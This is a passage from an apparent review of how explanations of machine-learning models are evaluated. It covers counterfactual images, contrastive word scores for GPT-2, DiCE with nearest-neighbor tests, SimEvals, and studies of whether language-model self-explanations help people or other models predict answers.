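Their mistake was understandable, since a counterfactual is supposed to show what must change to alter the prediction. The background did influence the network a little, and changing it flipped predictions about two-thirds as often as changing the block shape, which counted as relevant. The pictures couldn't show that the background's influence had no consistent direction. Sixt and colleagues recommend developing counterfactuals that alter only the relevant features. With real photographs, though, nobody knows in advance which features are relevant, and the reason for using an explanation is to find out. It might be easier to tell viewers how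 much each feature changed, at least for features that a program can measure.

The opposite problem is a change that flips the prediction but that nobody can see. Such a counterfactual is excellent when measured by proximity. Joshi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by searching only among realistic images. Invertible networks and generative models make changes more visible, but the changes people see most easily are not necessarily the ones that most affect the network's output.

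People's ideas about evidence also affected what they learned. Many expected a relevant feature to fit every picture. One participant reasoned that color couldn't matter, because there were blue Stretchies as well as blue Peekies. Most people who thought this way missed the color bias, while those who looked for tendencies coped better with the exceptions. Counterfactual rows may have helped with color partly because they show the same tendency repeatedly, without exceptions.

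All this concerns whether people know which features matter, not whether they can predict what the network will answer. Sixt and colleagues chose the easier task because an earlier experiment had found that people were very inaccurate at predicting a neural network's output. They mention that Mertes and colleagues had tested counterfactual images on a prediction task in 2020. A prediction test with these animals would need to use the ambiguous ones to show whether knowing about the color bias improves predictions. The network was 96.7% accurate, so anyone who knew how the legs differ could predict nearly all of its answers on a random set of pictures.

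### The changes people make themselves

If minimal changes are often hard to see, perhaps designers should imitate the changes that people make. Delaney and colleagues gave 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified, and a simple tool for drawing and erasing. In a typical task, the network had classified a 5 as a 3, and the student was asked to edit the image to help the network recognize the 5. Half of the students were told to make the smallest changes possible.

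The students changed the images more than three of the four counterfactual programs did. Students asked to make the smallest changes possible changed the images less than the other students did, but still more than those three programs. The fourth program, which builds new images with a generative model, made changes about as large as the students' or larger. In a pilot study, five people edited quick sketches of objects. When the network had misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, they added rotor blades. The programs changed scattered pixels, with no visible effect.

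Delaney and colleagues compared the programs' images with the average of all the students' edits. This average can't be further from the original image than the individual edits are on average, so averaging can't have exaggerated one of their two main findings, that people make large changes. But averaging also smooths away individual quirks, so it may have affected the other finding by making the human versions look more typical of a 5 than the individual drawings were.

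Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals based on typical members of the other class. But the students may have made large edits for a more practical reason. The tool, as described, let them draw, erase and start again, but did not show how the network classified their edits. Without knowing where the decision boundary was, they had good reason to go well past it to be sure of crossing it. The network was much more confident in the human versions, averaging 0.94 for the correct digit compared with 0.62 for versions from a standard minimal-change program. If the students had seen the network's output after each stroke, as Arora and colleagues' participants did with hotel reviews, many might have stopped sooner.

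The study also did not test what anyone learned from the images. A digit redrawn as a perfect 5 is easy to recognize, but it shows only that the network can classify a clear 5, which a viewer would have assumed anyway. In the Alien Zoo game, players got slightly better results with the closest counterfactuals than with ones taken from the training data. The best counterfactual for an image may be the one with the smallest change that a person can see, but none of these experiments tested that.

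### Why this word rather than that one

Explaining why a language model chose one word doesn't necessarily explain why it didn't choose another. This problem doesn't arise with a lender's classifier that has only two outputs, because whatever makes approval more likely makes refusal less likely. A language model chooses the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from tens of thousands. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2, an early language model with 1.5 billion parameters, continues with "barking". An ordinary feature-importance method tends to highlight "from", because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing". That is true, but it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" rather than "walking", which also ends in "-ing".

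Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, addressed this by scoring each word for its effect on the *difference* between two outputs. The simplest version erases a word and sees what happens. Let *q*(*t*) be the model's output for the token it chose, *q*(*f*) its output for the alternative, and *q*₋ᵢ the same outputs after erasing word *i*. The contrastive score is

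$$S^*_i = \big[q(t) - q_{-i}(t)\big] - \big[q(f) - q_{-i}(f)\big]$$

The first bracket is the ordinary score, which measures how much the word supports the chosen token. The second measures how much it supports the alternative. Suppose erasing "from" lowers the outputs for both "barking" and "crying" by 4. Its ordinary score is 4, but its contrastive score is 0. If erasing "dog" lowers "barking" by 2 and raises "crying" by 0.5, the contrastive score for "dog" is 2 − (−0.5) = 2.5. "Dog" is now the most important word because it raises "barking" relative to "crying". If the alternative is "walking", the highlighted word becomes "stop", since people mostly stop things they find annoying.

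Another version avoids running the model again for every word. It uses the gradient, which measures how quickly the difference between the two outputs would change if the numbers that represent a word changed slightly:

$$S^*_i = \nabla_{x_i}\big[q(t) - q(f)\big] \cdot x_i$$

Here *xᵢ* is the list of numbers that represents word *i*. Again, the score equals the word's ordinary score for the chosen token minus its ordinary score for the alternative.

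These explanations score how much each feature contributes to the model's choice of one output over a named alternative. They are contrastive but not counterfactual, because the reader never sees an edited sentence that gets a different output. Experimenters can isolate the value of the contrast by showing people the same kind of highlighting with and without it, whereas most experiments compare a counterfactual with an explanation in a different format.

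Yin and Neubig first checked the scores against grammar. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" rules out "herself", so a good explanation should rank it highly. Contrastive scores generally identified such words better than ordinary scores did, especially when the word was further back. When the word came immediately before the output, ordinary scores were sometimes better, perhaps because the gradient method tends to pick the last word anyway.

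### Predicting GPT-2

In their user study, Yin and Neubig chose 20 pairs of easily confused words, such as "herself" and "himself" or "summer" and "winter". Ten graduate students in machine learning read the beginnings of sentences and judged to which of the two words GPT-2 assigned the higher probability. Each student worked on ten pairs, with 40 sentences per pair, for a total of 4,000 judgments. For each pair, the student saw either one randomly chosen kind of explanation or none, and this stayed the same for all 40 sentences. As in Hase and Bansal's forward task, the model was right on half of the items.

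| Explanation | Accuracy | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | |
| Gradient, ordinary | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient, contrastive | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Adding a contrast raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points with either method. The effect was also 1.5 points in a statistical model that accounted for differences between students and between word pairs, with a *p*-value of exactly .050. Yin and Neubig describe the improvement as significant, but it barely meets that standard and amounts to one or two more correct answers per hundred.

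The explanation effect was largest for contrastive gradient scores, at 4.2 points. Yin and Neubig take the results to suggest that all four kinds of explanation help, but the evidence is thin. The 95% margin of error on the 4.2 points would be about 4.7 points even if all the answers were independent. The true margin is wider, because the answers came from ten people in blocks of 40 sentences and so weren't independent.

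When GPT-2 was wrong, people predicted its choice at close to chance, with or without explanations. They seem mostly to have predicted the word that fitted the sentence. It is unclear on which sentences the contrast helped, if it helped at all. In the table, it seems to have helped most when GPT-2 was wrong, which would make it more valuable than the average implies. In the statistical model, however, people gained 2.6 points when GPT-2 was right and lost 1.0 when it was wrong.

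The students rated contrastive erasure scores useful 64.9% of the time, compared with 46.5% for ordinary ones, although their accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. Unlike the ratings in Hase and Bansal's experiment, these were somewhat related to accuracy. With contrastive erasure, students were right 70.5% of the time when they found the explanation useful and 53.7% when they didn't. That may be partly because easy sentences make it easier both to predict correctly and to find the explanation useful.

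### Whether the highlights give the answer away

Participants in this experiment could see the explanation of an output while they predicted that output. Hase and Bansal avoided this in forward simulation because an explanation may reveal the answer. Yin and Neubig argue that this is less of a concern with highlighted words, since it isn't easy to infer the output from them. They also wanted to know whether an explanation helps people predict the output for the example it explains.

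However, contrastive highlights can reveal a model's choice even to a reader who knows nothing about the model, because swapping the chosen token and the alternative in the formula reverses the sign of every score. Suppose a sentence mentions Katherine and the options are "herself" and "himself". Red marks words that made GPT-2's choice more likely, and blue marks words that made it less likely. If "Katherine" is red, GPT-2 probably chose "herself", and if it is blue, probably "himself". A reader can work this out just by knowing that Katherine is usually a woman's name.

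Ordinary highlights reveal less about the model's answer, because a word such as "from" can support both options. Some of the 1.5-point advantage of contrastive highlights may therefore have come from making the answer easier to infer rather than from teaching people how the model behaves. But accuracy stayed below 66%, so if the colors did reveal the answer, the students made little use of them. Many sentences may have had no word as informative as "Katherine", or the highlights may have been too noisy to interpret.

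Revealing the output through color is a problem when a prediction score is meant to measure the reader's knowledge of the model. It doesn't matter to a designer who wants to help someone understand one output, since she would usually show the output as well. One remedy is to compute the word scores in a fixed direction, always for "herself" rather than "himself", whichever GPT-2 chose. Red would then mean "supports *herself*", and the reader would have to weigh the evidence for each pronoun to predict the output. The highlights would still contain information about the output, but the color of a single word would no longer reveal it.

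A cleaner test would check whether what students learned transfers to sentences without highlights. Each student already saw 40 sentences in a row for the same pair of words, so the experimenters could have removed the highlights from the last ten. If students who had seen contrastive highlights then predicted GPT-2's choice between "herself" and "himself" better than students who had seen none, those students would have learned something about GPT-2. Later language models can also explain their answers in words, which can leak far more than a highlight because the explanation may state the answer.

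## Algorithms and language models in place of human participants

Most of the human experiments were too small to tell one kind of explanation from another, and larger ones are expensive. A cheaper option is to give the explanations to a program, have it predict the model's output on other inputs, and count how often it is right. A program can answer thousands of questions, and boredom and forgetting don't affect its accuracy. If it scores badly, the explanations probably contain little information about the model, at least in a form the program can use. If it scores well, the information is there, but people may still be unable to use it.

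### A nearest-neighbor classifier as the reader

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, proposed a test of this kind for counterfactuals. They also introduced DiCE, one of the two programs in Suffian and colleagues' version of the Alien Zoo. DiCE finds *k* counterfactuals for the same input, *c*₁ to *c*ₖ, by solving

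$$\arg\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} \text{loss}(f(c_i), y') + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i} d(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det(K)$$

The first two terms serve the same purpose as in Wachter and colleagues' method, and the last term rewards variety. *K* is a table with an entry of 1/(1 + distance) for each pair of counterfactuals, and its determinant grows as the counterfactuals move apart. For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if the distance between them is 1.

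The test has four steps:

1. DiCE generates up to ten counterfactuals for an input.
2. A nearest-neighbor classifier stores these and the original input. It gives any new point the class of whichever stored example is closest.
3. The experimenters sample 1,000 points around the original input.
4. They compare the nearest-neighbor classifier's answers for these points with the real model's.

A person could generalize from the examples better than the nearest-neighbor classifier, which Mothilal and colleagues treat as a best case of how a person might do so. The loan applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 15, and her counterfactual is an income of 50. A new applicant is closer to the counterfactual than to her whenever his income is above 45, whatever his debt. The classifier would therefore approve someone with an income of 47 and a debt of 15, although the lender refuses him. A person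 who understood that 50 was the lowest sufficient income would predict the refusal.

The nearest-neighbor classifier always puts its boundary halfway between the two examples, so here it would predict better with a counterfactual of 60 than with the correct minimum of 50. This makes the classifier an odd test of counterfactuals, which designers usually want as close to the original as possible.

### How the counterfactuals compared with LIME

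Mothilal and colleagues ran the test on small neural networks trained on public datasets about income, loans and reoffending. Most points near an input get the same prediction as the input, so a classifier could score well by always predicting that class. They therefore used the F1 score for the other class, which is high only if the classifier finds most of the points in that class and most of the points it assigns to the class belong there.

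On the income data, with four counterfactuals and the closest set of test points, the nearest-neighbor classifier had an F1 score of 0.44. LIME's linear formula, fitted to 5,000 sampled points, scored 0.19. The nearest-neighbor classifier also scored higher than LIME on this dataset at greater distances and with more counterfactuals. But 0.44 is still low, and could mean, for example, that the classifier was wrong about 56% of the people it labeled as high earners and missed 56% of the real ones.

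The LendingClub loan data were an exception. With ten counterfactuals and the closest test points, the nearest-neighbor classifier had a lower F1 score than LIME because it missed too many of the loans that the model expected borrowers to repay. But its predictions of repayment were right 61% of the time, compared with 19% for LIME, which predicted repayment for most points.

Scores rose quickly over the first few counterfactuals, and Mothilal and colleagues suggest that two may be enough for a nearest-neighbor classifier to approximate the model reasonably well near an input. In the loan example, if the applicant also learns from a second counterfactual that a debt of 10 would have been enough, the nearest-neighbor classifier refuses only people with incomes below 45 *and* debts above 12.5 (with each feature scaled by its typical variation, as before). The resulting L-shaped boundary is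 a crude version of the lender's sloping one, but it takes debt into account.

The results can't show whether counterfactuals help most with cases that closely resemble the explained one, as the geometry implies, because the experimenters limited distance only for continuous features. They drew categorical features at random from all possible values. The income data had two continuous features and six categorical ones, so even a "close" test point could differ from the original in occupation, race, sex and marital status.

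The results also don't show that people would learn more from counterfactuals than from LIME. The experimenters used a fixed rule to turn each type of explanation into predictions, and the rule may matter as much as the explanation. People don't usually compute LIME's formula for every new case when they see its scores, or measure distances when they see a counterfactual. Mothilal and colleagues left testing with people for future work.

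### A program that learns how to use explanations

Chen and colleagues train a neural network to use the explanations, rather than choosing in advance a rule for how a reader would use them. They call these tests SimEvals. For forward simulation, each training example contains a person's features, the income model's prediction for that person, and an explanation of that prediction. The network learns to produce the prediction from the other two. A LIME explanation has one score per feature, so it roughly doubles the length of the network's input. Chen and colleagues then test the network on 250 new people, again with explanations, and compare its accuracy with that of a network trained without explanations.

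Chen and colleagues also tested what they call counterfactual reasoning, or judging whether the model's output would rise if one named feature increased. The inputs were pieces of furniture with a height, a length and a price, and the question was whether a longer piece would cost more. Each piece had its own pricing model, so the network couldn't succeed by memorizing a single one. The researchers gave the same task to 80 people online, 20 for each kind of explanation. Each participant answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions without it.

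The table gives the main results. The human figures for forward simulation come from Hase and Bansal's tests on tabular data.

| Task | Explanation | Network, 16 training examples | Network, 1,000 training examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | None | 82.3% | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| | Anchor | 89.2% | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | LIME, full output | 94.2% | 100% | 81.9% |
| | LIME, weights only | 86.3% | 96.3% | |
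| Longer furniture | None | 55.6% | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | LIME | 94.5% | 99.7% | 69.4% |

In forward simulation, the network's results appear to match people's, with LIME best, followed by Anchor and then no explanation. The match seems to depend partly on LIME's full output including its own prediction of the model's answer, which the network could learn to repeat. When Chen and colleagues gave the network only the weights, LIME did worse than Anchor with 16, 32 or 100 training examples and better only with 1,000, though the differences were small.

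The human ranking is also uncertain. Hase and Bansal's estimates for LIME and Anchor differed by about 6 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points if the two are treated as independent. Their figures for tabular data combine forward and counterfactual simulation, but the network did only forward simulation. Their participants also did the forward task without explanations of the test inputs, while the network always had those explanations. The two tests therefore measured different things, and with only three conditions, their rankings could easily match by chance.

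The furniture results are better evidence because people and the network did the same task with the same information. Both did best with LIME by a wide margin, and people who saw it did significantly better than every other group. This makes sense because LIME's score for length approximates the slope of the price with respect to length, so if the score is positive, the answer is usually yes. The network learned this from as few as four examples. Many but not all people learned it too, and those with LIME averaged about 69% correct after 15 practice questions.

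With SHAP, people scored 41.4% (95% interval about 35% to 48%). This looks worse than guessing, though Chen and colleagues describe it as no better. A SHAP score doesn't show how increasing a feature would change the prediction. The loan applicant's income, for instance, has a negative score, yet a higher income would help her. In a pilot study with more detailed instructions, many participants took a positive score for length to mean that a longer piece would cost more. The network's score of 52.5% shows that SHAP contains little usable information for this task, but doesn't indicate that SHAP might mislead people.

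### Why SimEvals left counterfactuals out

Neither of these tests included a counterfactual explanation. Chen and colleagues left out Hase and Bansal's decision-boundary, Prototype and Composite explanations on the grounds that none had outperformed the standard methods. None had outperformed LIME, but decision-boundary explanations had a slightly larger effect on tabular data than Anchor did.

They left counterfactuals out of the furniture task for a better reason. A counterfactual can change any feature, and one that changes only a table's height gives no information about what would happen if the table were longer. Even one that changes both can mislead. If a taller, longer table costs less, the extra height may have lowered the price while the extra length raised it. Counterfactual explanations can therefore be a poor aid to counterfactual simulation when they don't isolate the feature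 in question.

A SimEval of counterfactuals would be easy to build. Chen and colleagues suggest giving the network the original input and the counterfactual side by side, but in forward simulation this would reveal the answer. If the counterfactual raises a loan applicant's income, for example, the lender must have refused her. An experimenter could avoid this by supplying explanations during training and removing them for the test, as Hase and Bansal did with people.

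*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) compared SimEvals with an existing human study of fraud detection. Neither found a statistically significant difference between three explanation methods, and the paper took this as further support for running SimEvals before user studies. But the comparison had limited statistical power, and two tests too weak to detect a modest difference can easily both find none.

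### Learning a rule or learning a case

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, and other language models can read those explanations. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* offers a way to score such explanations that distinguishes learning a rule from learning a single case. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. The explanation lets the reader predict answers to many questions, but it is useful only if those predictions match the model's answers.

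The researchers measure these two qualities separately. They have language models write follow-up questions, and people judge which answer, if any, the explanation implies for each. Let *C\** be the set of questions for which it implies an answer. The *precision* of the explanation is the share of these on which the reader's prediction, *h*(*x′*), matches the model's actual answer, *o*(*x′*):

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbb{1}\big[h(x') = o(x')\big]$$

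*Generality* is 1 minus the average similarity, *α*, between pairs of questions in the same set:

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \operatorname{average}\; \alpha(x', x'')$$

An explanation that applies only to near copies of the original question has low generality, because those questions all resemble one another. In the loan example, "with an income of 50, you would have got it" has high precision but low generality when applied only to applicants with a debt of 15. If a reader takes it to mean that the lender approves everyone with an income of 50, the explanation has higher generality but lower precision.

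The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that require several facts. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, against 50% for guessing. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, explaining that people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer for pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it was not hard to find.

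Precision and generality were almost unrelated (correlations between −0.01 and 0.05), so an explanation that covers more questions is no more or less likely to be right about them. Precision was also almost unrelated to how plausible people found the explanation (a correlation of about 0.01). As in the experiments on classifiers, people's approval of an explanation was a poor guide to whether it helped them predict.

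These precision scores don't measure how much the explanations help, because nobody predicted the answers without them. A reader who knows that GPT-4 is usually right could predict many of its answers by answering the questions correctly. The scores also omit questions for which the explanation implies no answer, which were more than 40% of the yes-or-no questions. Hase and Bansal required people to answer every item for this reason. Generality doesn't fully make up for the omission, because it measures how varied the remaining questions are, not how many were dropped.

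### People and language models as predictors

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, from January 2026, supplies the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation. Predictors first saw a question, a model's answer and a follow-up question, and guessed the model's answer to the follow-up. They then guessed again after also seeing the model's explanation of its first answer. The researchers made follow-up questions in seven ways, such as replacing "all" with "some", adding background facts or changing an assumption in the question.

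Explanations raised the accuracy of 28 people from 61.4% to 63.4%. This is about 14 more correct answers out of 700, and the margin of error would be about 5 points even if the answers were independent. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of the participants' written reasons show how an explanation could raise confidence without raising accuracy. One participant decided that the model would call police work dangerous because its explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs. The researchers cite this as a persuasive detail that didn't determine the model's answer.

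Language models gained far more from the explanations than people did. Average accuracy rose by about 30 points for a weaker predictor and 15 for a stronger one. These averages cover explanations from three models, while people saw only GPT-4's, so the comparison isn't exact. The language models could apparently also decline to answer. Before seeing explanations, the weaker one was right on 40.5% of the questions with added background facts, which is worse than chance and suggests that declined questions counted as wrong. If so, explanations may have raised its score partly by leading it to answer more often, much as the "Don't know" button may have affected Warren and colleagues' results.

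On the questions that people also answered, the language model made the same prediction as people about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. By contrast, in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but both had detailed instructions for judging what an explanation implied. A language model can apparently interpret an explanation much as people do and still make different predictions.

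### Explanations tested on altered questions

The experimenters test these language-model explanations on altered questions, but none of the explanations is itself a counterfactual. DiCE does generate counterfactuals, and the nearest-neighbor test evaluates them on points sampled around the original input.

The distinction matters most when an alteration changes a condition that the answer depends on. In the January 2026 experiment, people did worst on follow-ups that changed an assumption in the original question. They got 36% correct before seeing explanations and 40% after. One participant noted that the explanation applied "if all conditions align", but that the follow-up had changed a condition, so it was unclear whether the model would still answer that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737.

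A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would reverse a classifier's answer. A language model can write such an explanation of its own answer, but the explanation may be false. A program such as DiCE can run the classifier on the changed input and confirm that the prediction flips. To check a language model's claim, someone has to ask it the changed question. An unchecked false claim would most mislead a predictor that interprets it correctly and relies on it, so a predictor that is better at interpreting explanations wouldn't necessarily make fewer errors.

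*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* uses an even looser counterfactual test, in which the "counterfactual" question is another question about the same passage, chosen at random. The researchers had three small language models answer 1,204 pairs of questions and used GPT-5-mini, instead of human participants, to predict the second answer in each pair, with or without an explanation of the first.

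Some explanations were feature-importance scores put into words, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". Others were reasons the model gave after answering, or the step-by-step reasoning it wrote before answering. The table shows how much each type raised the percentage of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
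| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most important word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Important features, rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Reasons given after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

These gains are much larger than the 2 points that people gained in the other experiment, but they don't all come from learning about the model. When the researchers used Llama's step-by-step reasoning to predict the *other* models' answers, accuracy still rose by an average of 18.2 points. About three-quarters of the 24-point gain therefore seems to come from help with the passage. In one case, the reasoning stated that the passage didn't mention an "Office of Eastern Medicine". The follow-up question asked when that office was founded, so any competent reader could tell from the reasoning that the passage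 had no answer.

The comparison suggests a useful control, in which some predictors get an explanation from the model they are predicting and others get one from a different model. For Llama, the difference would be about 6 points, which is a better estimate of how much the reasoning revealed about Llama in particular.

The researchers also trained smaller language models on the explanations and measured how well they imitated the original models. Step-by-step reasoning helped in this test too. But the gains from the important sentences and words were weakly or negatively related to GPT-5-mini's gains. If two models disagree about which explanations are useful, at least one of them must be a poor guide to which explanations help people.

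### Predictions that bypass the explanation

A capable predictor may not need the explanation, as with the language models that scored above 70% from the class names alone in Poché and colleagues' test. If such a model scored 75% with an explanation, the explanation would account for only a small part of the score. An explanation's apparent value can also depend on the predictor. In the January 2026 experiment, the stronger language model gained half as much as the weaker one, in part because it already predicted many answers correctly.

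A language model can also keep all the examples in its input and refer to them for each prediction, so it may do well with explanations that people would forget before the test.

Bombassei De Bona and colleagues compared language models with people more directly by rerunning Celar and Byrne's study of counterfactual and causal explanations with language models as the participants. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but some matched the human results better than others. Without the human results, a researcher wouldn't know which model to rely on.

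### Computed scores

Some evaluations score the counterfactuals themselves, on measures such as proximity and sparsity, instead of testing prediction. DiCE adds diversity, the average distance between counterfactuals for the same input. Diversity conflicts with proximity because a program has to search further from the original input to find a more varied set.

Mothilal and colleagues found that DiCE's counterfactuals were much more diverse than those from simpler versions of the program, up to eleven times as diverse on the LendingClub data. Yet on the other datasets, the nearest-neighbor classifier predicted about as well with the less diverse sets. A large improvement in a computed score can thus make little difference to how well even a program predicts from the counterfactuals.

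Liedeker and colleagues found that computed scores are also weak guides to people's ratings. Even close agreement with ratings would not have shown that the counterfactuals helped people predict the classifier's behavior. To learn whether closer or sparser counterfactuals are better teaching aids, researchers would have to vary proximity and sparsity and test people's predictions on new cases.
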